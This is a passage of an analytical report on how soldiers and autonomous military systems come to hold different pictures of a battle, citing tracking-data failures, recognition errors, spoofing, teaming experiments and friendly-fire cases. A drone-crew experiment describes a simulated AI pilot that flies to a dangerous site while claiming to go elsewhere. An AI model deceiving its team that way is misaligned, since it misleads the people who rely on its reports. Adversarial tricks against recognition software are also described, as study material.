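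The best overall results come from a 1999 exercise by the All Services Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which tested how well US air-defence units shared identities. The numbers are classified, so Masinsin published traffic-light ratings instead. Completeness got yellow, for a minor effect on the mission. Commonality, rated separately over land and over water, was between green and yellow in one case and between yellow and red in the other. Two measures got the worst rating:

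- Clarity was red, for a significant effect, because operators saw many duplicate tracks.
- Continuity of identity was also red. Aircraft that crews had identified went back to "unknown" when they manoeuvred or flew below radar coverage, and friendly tracks became mixed up with hostile groups.

One officer's colour ratings show that identity was among the worst failures, and identity matters most in a decision to shoot. The ratings aren't enough to estimate how often a crew would have fired on a friend.

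Many of the differences came from rules that each machine was following correctly. Link 16 has eight categories of identity, including "suspect", "neutral" and "assumed friend", which Link 11 lacks. A "suspect" track that passed from one link to the other could disappear from the display, become "unknown", or become "hostile", so that the receiving operator saw a tentative identification as a definite one. A Marine air operations centre could store 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that. Exercises off Virginia exceeded the limit when the local airports were busy. Some systems had not adopted an optional change to the message standard, and these failed to display where ballistic missiles would land.

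Fairbairn (2006), in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, blamed ambiguous written specifications, which builders had implemented in different ways. The programme responded by producing the specification as a working computer model, so that builders would have less to interpret.

The US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that these faults could lead forces to fire on the wrong target. *Joint Military Operations* (GAO, 1998) describes a command system that its owners had modified without having it recertified. In a joint exercise, it had trouble exchanging data with another system, which led to the simulated shoot-down of an airliner. Testers also found numerous problems with a data terminal on F-15 fighters and warned that these could have killed many pilots in real operations. The Air Force disagreed with their assessment. GAO added that even a certified system may never have been tested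 with every system it will later work with.

Sharing raw radar measurements instead of finished tracks removes some of these problems, because every unit builds its picture from the same detections. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability works this way. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) describes a four-hour stress test in 2001 in which 11 units shared 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. Grant managed the programme at the laboratory that conceived it, but it was the Navy's own evaluators who judged the shipboard version effective after the test campaign. Grant also cites modelling in which sensors left outside the network only made the joint picture less consistent and less clear.

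Raw measurements help only if the radars are well aligned. According to Bath, if software can't reduce the alignment errors below the normal uncertainty of a track, it may be better for each radar to build its own tracks first. When alignment is good, adding a ship's fast radar to the data from a slow airborne one can reduce the chance of a swap by a factor of ten or more.

Tracking has improved since 1999. Work by CNA in the 1990s helped produce an algorithm for merging duplicate tracks that is now nearly universal in US and allied systems. But the old errors have reappeared in new equipment, even inside a single aircraft. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the fighter's computer sometimes showed one target as two because it failed to combine data from different sensors. Pilots removed the extra target by switching off some of the sensors, but the Pentagon's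 test office called this loss of information "unacceptable for combat".

There is less evidence about newer networks. Shephard Media's *Northrop’s IBCS tested in joint environment* describes a successful live test in which the US Army's new air-defence command system corrected radar biases and distinguished between aircraft flying close together, but the test was reported without error rates. GAO found that the Pentagon had formally assessed only two of ten approved data-link changes for close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, in joint or multinational events. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* describes analysts still copying data by hand from one system to another, a practice the Pentagon hopes to end.

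### Recognition outside the training conditions

Tracking locates an object, and recognition software tries to identify it. This software is vulnerable to distribution shift, a mismatch between its training data and the conditions of use.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental system trained to recognise a single missile in images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The figures are old and come from one officer's public remarks, but they illustrate two separate failures, low accuracy and a confidence score that gave users no sign of it.

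Information theory's measure of surprise quantifies the effect of the second failure. A soldier who believed the machine's 90% confidence would average about 2.5 bits of surprise on learning whether it was right, while one who knew the true rate was 25% would average only 0.8. The machine is equally inaccurate in both cases, so the extra 1.7 bits come entirely from its misleading confidence.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 on Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or below 30% in snow. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of the two would be right in 43% of cases. If Maven's accuracy fell to 30% and the analysts' stayed at 84%, that would rise to 64%, though snow would surely hinder the analysts to some extent too. Image recognition has improved greatly since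 then, so these figures don't measure the best current systems. They show why a team needs to know how often its members disagree, as well as how accurate each one is.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that such drops surprise people because performance can fall quickly even after changes a person would expect to be irrelevant. A soldier who can still recognise a truck from an odd angle has no reason to warn anyone that the machine might not recognise it.

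Testing can also make a system less reliable outside the test conditions. If engineers train a system on images from every climate but then repeatedly adjust it to pass trials in temperate Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, where it had performed adequately before. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as a plausible scenario but don't measure it. Soldiers might see tropical images listed in the training records and wrongly conclude that the system was ready for use there.

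According to Holland Michel, an autonomous system's data can fail not only through distribution shift but also by being incomplete, irrelevant or inaccurate. Mud on half of a supply vehicle's camera lens makes its data incomplete, a camera that has slipped to point at the sky collects irrelevant data, and a badly calibrated rangefinder produces inaccurate data. With distribution shift, a sharp, accurate picture of a snowy road can still differ from everything in a training set collected in summer. This mismatch may be the hardest of these problems to detect, because every sensor is working properly.

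Some machine errors are obvious to a person who sees the same image, but a soldier who receives only the coordinates and the label cannot spot them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about Holland Michel's study, describes a 2020 demonstration by a military sensor company. An executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the video showed a person walking in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets.

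Soldiers who know from testing that a camera confuses trees with civilians can prepare for that mistake by checking for trees. But Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, an error nobody had seen it make before. The soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

A machine could in principle warn its teammates that a scene is unfamiliar, but the confidence figure that many classifiers produce is a poor warning. These classifiers give each category a score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a system knows only tanks, trucks and cars, and is shown a tractor, which fits none of these categories. It scores the tractor 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car. The usual formula raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum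 of all three, which gives 94% for "tank". That figure means only that "tank" fits much better than "truck" or "car".

Engineers can instead add a separate detector that compares each new image with the training data. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If only 2% of images are unfamiliar, about three in four of its alarms will be false, and soldiers may learn to ignore them. If the unit then moves to a region where 60% of images are unfamiliar, 96% of the alarms will be genuine, and soldiers who have learned to ignore them would need to start trusting them.

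### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

An enemy can cause these failures on purpose. Jamming drowns out a signal, spoofing substitutes a false one, and a decoy imitates a target.

Jamming is usually the easiest to notice, because the receiver can no longer calculate its position. A drone may then navigate by adding up its own accelerations, but a small constant error in these produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. If jamming has also cut the radio link, its teammates can't find out its estimated position. They know the team's plan and may reasonably expect the drone to be following it.

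A spoofed receiver still appears to work. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and students at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The navigation system reported a drift that wasn't happening, and the crew steered the yacht off course to correct for it. People on board could feel the turn, but the electronic chart showed a straight line. This was one demonstration on a civilian ship, but it shows that people can follow a navigation system even when they have evidence it lacks. An uncrewed boat with no independent way of sensing the turn would not have had that evidence.

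Differences in sensing can help a team resist deception if its members compare what they detect. In one experiment described by Popular Science, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. In another, a paper label reading "iPod" made software classify an apple as an iPod. Few people would fall for either trick. A robot clearing explosives might ignore a bomb labelled "soccer ball" that a soldier watching its camera feed would recognise immediately.

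Other deceptions work better on people. An inflatable tank has no hot engine, so it may fool a soldier with binoculars but not a thermal camera. If the enemy puts a heater inside, it may fool the camera too, though a scout who gets close enough can see the seams. So no fixed rule about whether to trust the machine or the person will work against an enemy who can choose which to deceive.

Decoys also make a sensor reading weaker evidence. Suppose a thermal camera detects a certain heat pattern from 80% of hostile trucks and 10% of other objects, so the pattern is 8 times likelier from a hostile truck than from another object. The enemy then adds heated decoys until they make up half of the objects that aren't hostile trucks, and 80% of the decoys produce the pattern. The ratio falls from 8 to about 1.8. If an object had a 50% chance of being a hostile truck before the detection, the correct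 probability afterwards falls from 89% to 64%. Soldiers who heard about the decoys at a briefing can allow for this, but a machine still using the old ratio will fire by mistake, as in the example of the hot evening.

Machines can also pass a deception on to people. Holland Michel, speaking to Popular Science, imagined a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, reports that an area is probably free of civilians. Soldiers who acted on the report wouldn't necessarily know it was wrong, and might have no time to check. The soldiers and the drone would then agree about the area, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

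### Trials and deployments in 2025 and 2026

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, concludes that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant pilot involvement. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, based this on experience and interviews, including with members of the US and Ukrainian forces. A pilot watching a drone's camera feed has much of the same information as the drone, but less of it as the pilot becomes less involved.

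Tests of uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters have begun to include weapons. In December 2025 a Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter supplied the targeting data and authorisation for the shot came from an E-7A radar plane. The test showed that the aircraft could share data well enough to hit a target. Because they relied on the same targeting data, it was a poor test of what would happen if their sensors produced conflicting data.

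At Fort Bragg in August 2026, US soldiers tried out machines for breaching obstacles such as minefields. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robotic breaching charges, drone swarms, mine detectors and defences against drones, including a turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire. The event was a demonstration, at which soldiers and companies collected feedback for future designs. To measure how the machines' information differed from the soldiers', testers would have to compare the mines the detectors reported with the mines actually present and with what the soldiers believed before they drove through.

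That comparison will matter more if the army adopts the tactics that Oliverio describes. Two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, propose sending autonomous systems ahead of crewed units to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. The crewed units would depend on machines for information about ground they had not yet seen, and would have little chance of noticing a mistake before they got there.

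In a Swedish test reported in September 2026, a drone acted more independently. According to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone chose and hit its target but relied on a map that people had drawn. Such a map can keep a drone away from places where its operators don't want an attack. But it can go out of date, like the supply vehicle's old map, for example if a friendly patrol later enters an area marked for attack.

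Accidents reveal assumptions that successful demonstrations leave hidden. Reuters reported in 2025 that a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California and another drone boat hit it and went over its deck. In an earlier accident, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. A crew towing a boat assumes that its engine will stay idle. That assumption is safe only if the crew, the boat's controls and the autonomy software all have the same information about who controls the engine.

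In Ukraine, autonomy has often been a response to jamming. If the radio link fails, many drones there can continue towards a target the operator has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't measure how often the software switched to a different vehicle after the operator lost video. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine that reportedly includes AI-based targeting. Its operator may be as unsure of the exact target as the user of an anti-radar loitering weapon.

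Coalition partners can end up with separate pictures of a battle even when their systems have little autonomy. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a Defense Daily commentary on the 2026 campaign against Iran, argues that the partners' national air-defence systems worked in parallel rather than together. No partner could see the others' pictures quickly or accurately enough to coordinate its fire, so two batteries could attack the same threat and waste interceptors that were hard to replace. The commentary calls these inefficiencies "systemic" and regards friendly fire as the most serious danger from the same cause.

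## Laboratory experiments with mixed teams of people and machines

Experimenters can repeat a task while changing only what each member of a small team can detect or look up, which commanders can't do with a battle. They then count how often people predict the machine correctly or finish the task.

### What people think a robot can see

To predict how a machine will react to its surroundings, a person has to judge what the machine has noticed. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that this is unusually hard with robots, because most people who deal with robots don't know how they perceive things. They tested the idea on 155 people in *Do You See what I See?* (2020), with a method psychologists had used to study whether toddlers understand false beliefs.

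Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot, moved the ball to the other basket, and asked the robot where the ball was. The robot answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which arm each participant looked at before either arm moved. A glance towards the first basket meant the participant thought the robot had missed the switch.

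With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who gave a usable glance expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. With a transparent shower curtain, 4 of 10 expected this, which is close to guessing. The robot in the video had no working vision, so no prediction was right or wrong. But if it had had a sensor that worked through cloth, those 11 predictions about the blackout curtain would have been wrong. The soldier who thinks a supply vehicle has stopped for a hedge makes the same kind of mistake.

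Thellman and Ziemke also tried baskets that made distinctive noises, and concluded that people expected the robot to work out the switch by ear. That result is hard to use because, although all eight usable glances went the same way, they report them as going to the arm that their own scheme assigns to a robot that can't hear the switch.

The experimenters then let people watch a robot with non-human vision at work. It pointed to the right basket despite the blackout curtain, or to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then levelled off at around 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came after one demonstration, and more than a quarter of predictions were still wrong after further ones.

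People may have learned less than these figures suggest. The robot was always right in one version and always wrong in the other, so a participant could score well by noticing that pattern, without forming any belief about curtains. Removing the curtain after the last trial would have shown whether participants had learned only the pattern or had formed a belief about the curtain.

A written briefing seemed to help less. Participants who first read an on-screen sentence about what the robot could or couldn't perceive predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for those who read nothing. Thellman and Ziemke concluded that such briefings might be of limited value, but the sample was too small to support much of a conclusion either way. With 74 usable glances, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 41. When the robot could see through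 the blackout curtain, the closest case to a soldier working beside a thermal camera, the sentence raised correct predictions by a statistically significant 42 points.

Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, studied Pepper, a robot that sees less than people expect. Its camera covers about 54 degrees from side to side, while people can see more than 180. Forty-one participants, aged 18 to 30, built a toy aeroplane using parts and tools from a table in front of the robot. For each of four objects, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. They wore headsets that could add virtual markers to the scene.

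| Marker | Correct guesses | Average time | Confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 5.7 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 5.6 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s | 5.9 |

Marking the edge of the robot's view on the table worked best. The panels, which covered the area the robot couldn't see, were quick to interpret but misled some participants. Because the panels looked semi-transparent, these participants took them for beams of vision and concluded that the robot could see the objects in that area.

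People who were right 66% of the time felt about as sure as people who were right 95% of the time, so the less accurate group had little reason to ask the robot what it could see. The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because Wang and colleagues compared each score with chance rather than with the unaided score, and everyone had done the task three times before seeing the panels or the table blocks. A marker of this kind shows only where a camera is looking, so it wouldn't reveal that the software had mistaken a tree for a person.

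A machine could also estimate what its teammates have seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot watched a person in a household scenario and estimated where that person believed things were. Its estimates of these beliefs were considerably more accurate than the beliefs themselves. But the method assumed that the person perceived perfectly and recognised objects as the robot did. If a military vehicle made the same assumption and detected a man behind a hedge, it would conclude that the soldier beside it had seen him too.

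### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Predicting one gesture is much simpler than working together for hours. The longest series of experiments on extended teamwork comes from a simulated drone control station in Arizona, where Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others studied three-member crews that communicated by text.

Each member has information that the others need. The navigator knows the targets and the limits on speed and height around them, the pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer knows the camera settings needed for a good picture. For every target, the navigator must send the limits to the pilot, the pilot and photographer must agree on a height and speed, and the photographer must report whether the picture was good. If any of these messages comes late, the aircraft may pass the target before the crew is ready.

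*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 crews over five 40-minute missions. In ten crews, the pilot was a program, built on a model of human cognition, that read and wrote text messages. In another ten, the pilot was a novice, like the other two members. In the last ten, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script, asking for information and passing it on at the right moments.

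| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Scripted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (starting from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (starting from 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (starting from 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates volunteered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the scripted expert scored 60% more than novice crews, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. The difference in score between the synthetic and novice crews could easily have been due to chance. All three kinds of crew divided the information among the roles in the same way, and two of the three members were always ordinary volunteers, so most of the improvement probably came from how promptly one member shared and requested information. Differences in data did far less harm when someone anticipated what information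 each member would need.

The same pattern appeared when the experimenters introduced surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of dealing with a surprise were about four times higher for crews with an expert pilot than for crews with a novice, and about seven times higher than for crews with a synthetic pilot. Cooke and colleagues report that the synthetic crews asked for information more than they volunteered it. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, add that these crews both asked for and volunteered less information than the all-human crews. Over the five missions, questions about other members' status fell by about half in the novice crews, as people learned to send information before anyone asked, but started low and stayed low in the synthetic crews.

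Demir and colleagues attribute this to the program having information about its own needs but not about when its teammates needed something. They also argue that its behaviour led the people around it to volunteer less too. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review covering several industries, also links the weaker coordination of such teams to machines that fail to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens.

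Some of the deficit was due to the technology of the time. The program misunderstood loosely worded messages, so participants had to write to it from a template, and in four missions it stopped interacting with its crew. Today's language models would understand most of those messages, but that would solve only part of the problem, because a pilot that understands every message can still fail to tell the photographer about a change of height.

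An earlier experiment in the series tested whether believing that the pilot was a machine changes how people behave. In 20 crews the pilot was always human, but the experimenters told half the crews that it was synthetic. Those crews planned less and were less efficient at targets, though they reported a lower workload and liked their pilot more. The evidence that the belief caused these differences is weak, because 90% of the deceived participants said, when asked later, that they had at some point suspected the pilot was human. The question itself may have prompted that answer.

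Demir and colleagues also measured how regular each crew's messages were. On their scale, 100% means the pattern of who writes when repeats perfectly, and 0% means it never repeats. In three example crews, the figure was 52% with the synthetic pilot, 47% with the expert and 34% with the novice. They conclude that crews did best with moderate regularity, because rigid crews adapted badly and irregular ones were disorganised. Part of the synthetic crew's regularity came from stretches when all three members were silent, so a regular pattern of messages does not show that teammates can predict the machine.

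#### What happened when things failed

In a later experiment, 20 crews flew ten missions each while the researchers caused failures. An experimenter played the synthetic pilot (the "Wizard of Oz" technique) so that it could fail on cue. Sometimes part of a crew member's display went blank, and the crew had to get the missing figures from someone else's screen. Sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or flew on before the photographer had finished. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while claiming to be going elsewhere.

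As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the blank displays but fewer of the pilot's own failures, and they coped poorly with the attack. A blank display is obvious, and the person using it knows what to ask for. When the pilot misunderstands a message, somebody else has to notice that its behaviour doesn't fit the situation. The drop in pilot failures overcome may not mean that crews got worse, because the failures varied in severity from mission to mission. Still, the results suggest that people learn to replace missing data more easily than to detect a teammate's wrong assumption.

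McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found that trust in the simulated pilot fell over time, and that the worst-performing crews trusted it least. Low trust may have hurt performance by discouraging people from working with the pilot, or poor scores may have lowered trust by leading people to blame it.

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested both possible remedies in 30 crews. For one group, the simulated pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual during a training mission, and nobody explained why. For another group, the training showed the pilot's shortcomings and encouraged people to keep trying when it misunderstood them. A control group received neither.

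The early messages had a lasting effect. Crews who had trained with them volunteered more information for every request, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected this training to help with equipment failures. Crews who had learned about the pilot's shortcomings trusted it more steadily but performed no better than the control group; knowing that it made mistakes was of limited use if they couldn't tell when it was making one.

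### Displays that show the machine's reasons

A transparency display shows people some of the machine's information without their having to ask. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe an experiment in which a planning program recommended rerouting a drone. When participants could see why, they accepted its advice twice as often, which is an improvement only if the advice is right. Their acceptance also no longer depended on how much they trusted the program, which suggests that they were judging each reason on its merits.

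Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency. The lowest shows what the machine is doing and intends to do. The next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested displays based on these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission.

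In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. Such differences in information also matter in the field. A participant who always followed the agent would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to work out when their own information overrode the agent's.

They did this better as the display showed more. Trust also rose, while workload and response time did not. The version that showed uncertainty always showed the reasoning too, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an uncertainty figure alone would help. The benefit of showing the reasoning is easier to explain. If the agent shows that it chose a route because it was the fastest, a person who knows that the commander wants to stay hidden can see at once that the agent didn't take this into account.

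More detail about an agent's reasoning can also make people perform worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles with a route-planning agent that was right 66% of the time. Participants who saw the agent's reasoning performed better, and were less inclined to accept bad advice, than those who saw none. When the display gave still more detail, performance fell and participants again became more inclined to accept bad advice. This experiment and the previous one used different tasks and displays, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that designers should show only the few facts that would change a person's mind, and a pilot's tablet has little room for more.

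### Facts that only one side has

In the Army experiments, participants did well partly because they knew something the agent didn't. Some researchers therefore see differences in information as the main reason to form a mixed team. On this view, removing those differences would eliminate the team's advantage.

A calculation shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose a person and a machine each identify vehicles as hostile or friendly with 80% accuracy. If they make identical mistakes, the team is also right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 96% of the time, but the team reaches 96% only if it always knows which one to believe when they disagree, which happens in 32% of cases. If it tosses a coin each time they disagree, it is right in half of those cases and in the 64% where both are right, which again comes to 80%. The team therefore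 benefits from having different information only if it can tell when each member is likely to be wrong.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) showed that people can make up for information that a model lacks. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. Those who could also see a photograph of the house, which the model couldn't, adjusted the model's estimates well enough that together they did better than either people or the model alone. This is an easy case, because anyone can guess that a shabby kitchen lowers the price and that a table of figures might not include it.

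Collaboration is harder when people have to work out what the machine is missing. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) told participants about relevant facts that a model had no access to. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's predictions, but people's own predictions didn't necessarily improve, and the effect depended on how much they already knew about the subject. Someone who learns that a model lacked a fact still has to decide how far to adjust its prediction.

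The broadest test is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. This second result varied with which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

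These figures suggest that a mixed team does not automatically benefit from its differences. People who are better at a task seem able to tell good advice from bad, while people who are worse at it often overrule the machine when they shouldn't. Losses occurred mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as deciding whether a vehicle is hostile. Results were more promising for creative tasks, such as writing.

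McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, found that mixed teams outperformed all-human ones, but teams made up only of AI agents did best. People in the mixed teams also rated their shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, and these ratings didn't predict performance. A commander therefore can't tell whether a mixed team is working well by asking its members how well they understand one another.

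The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about soldiers and machines with different sensors, because it sorted experiments by type of task and by whether the person or the machine did better alone, but not by whether the person had information that the machine lacked. A person who is less accurate than the machine has little to add when both look at the same X-ray or paragraph. But a soldier who has heard that a friendly convoy is due can be the only one able to prevent an attack on it, even if the machine is much better at recognising trucks.

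This distinction matters more as AI improves. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI now beats people at many more tasks. In more teams, therefore, a person who has the same information as the machine will make the result worse. But even a more capable machine can't use a briefing that only its human teammates received.

Newer work with language models is more encouraging. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people solved problems alone and with a language model, and found a real benefit from the combination. People who were better at inferring another's point of view did better with the model, but had no such advantage when they worked alone. They also got better answers at moments when they made more effort to take the model's perspective. They probably noticed what the model didn't know and told it. Because the problems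 were written, people could fill a gap in the model's information by typing a sentence. A soldier would need both a working link and a machine that accepts such corrections.

### When a more accurate machine makes a worse team

If the benefit of a mixed team depends on people knowing when the machine is wrong, updating the machine can remove that benefit. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues examined what happens when developers replace a model with a more accurate one that errs in different cases (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019).

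Suppose a recognition system examines 100 vehicles, 80 on clear ground and 20 in snow. It is right about all 80 on clear ground and wrong about all 20 in snow, so it is 80% accurate. Its users have learned that it fails in snow, so they accept its answers on clear ground and check the snowy images themselves, getting 18 of the 20 right. The team is therefore right about 98 vehicles.

An update raises the system's accuracy to 85%. It now gets 15 of the 20 vehicles in snow right but makes 10 new mistakes on clear ground. Its users still accept all its answers on clear ground, where 70 are correct and 10 are wrong, and they again get 18 right in the snow. The team's score therefore falls from 98 to 88, even though the machine's own score rose by five points.

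Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Their experiments with people confirmed that a more accurate update can reduce a team's performance. When they retrained models on three sets of real data, they also found that ordinary training methods don't produce compatible updates. They therefore penalise new mistakes more heavily during training than mistakes the old model also made. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but developers can choose by how much.

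Users eventually notice new errors and adjust, so the loss need not be permanent. People in the house-price task or the drone simulator could learn from a few mistakes without serious harm. But an air-defence crew might discover the first new error by shooting down a friendly aircraft, which is a reason to retest the crew as well as the software after an update.

### How far the results apply to soldiers

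Most of these participants were students. The 70 people in the main drone-crew experiment were undergraduates and graduates earning $10 an hour, and the average age in the study of Pepper's field of view was 21. Trained soldiers know their jobs better and have more practice working together, but they may also be more used to assuming that a teammate has seen what they have seen. So it is hard to say whether students make these mistakes more often than soldiers would.

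The tasks were also short. Pepper's audience made predictions for a few minutes, and even the drone crews worked together for only a day or two. Thellman and Ziemke's results suggest that people improve quickly after seeing a machine react, so months of joint training might remove many of the errors of a first encounter. But long familiarity could make people slower to notice when conditions change. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited applicability to the real world.

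The only attempt to deceive the team in these experiments was a simulated cyber-attack at the end of one drone mission. An adaptive enemy would look for situations in which people and machine disagree, or in which both are wrong. Average accuracy under neutral conditions is therefore a poor guide to how a team would do against such an enemy. The experiments also lacked fear, fatigue and the pressure of having two seconds to decide.

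Few experiments vary the sensors themselves, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on the Defense Science Board's claim. Many instead keep the information the same. In *When robots reshape teams*, for instance, search-and-rescue teams worked with either a human or a robot navigator, and the experimenters made sure that both gave the same information in response to the same question. That is a sensible way to study how people react to a robot, but it removes the difference that the Board was worried about. Members of the drone crews did have different information, but the differences came from their assigned roles and would have been the same if all three members had been human.

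A direct test would keep the machine and its rules the same and change only its camera or its briefing between trials. Before each move, the experimenters would ask its teammates to predict what it would do. They could then give some teammates the machine's readings, others practice with its rules, and a third group both, and measure how much each approach reduced wrong predictions.

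## Investigations of friendly-fire accidents

No armed force would run such a trial with live missiles, but accident investigators work backwards from a friendly-fire shot to reconstruct what each side could detect, look up or assume just before it.

The weapons in these accidents were mostly automated, with a person authorising fire, so the accidents are only an analogy for what could happen with autonomous systems. The analogy is close when the cause was missing information, because an autonomous battery could lack the same facts. It is weaker for recognition errors, because software that follows fixed rules doesn't mistake an aircraft for a missile in the way a learned classifier does, and engineers can read the rule afterwards.

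### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, their main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to a Defense Science Board task force (2005), they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended; eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

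Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriot's designers reused rules that assumed those conditions, even though Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

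#### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. As the second one descended, a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. McCarthy (2013) describes the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

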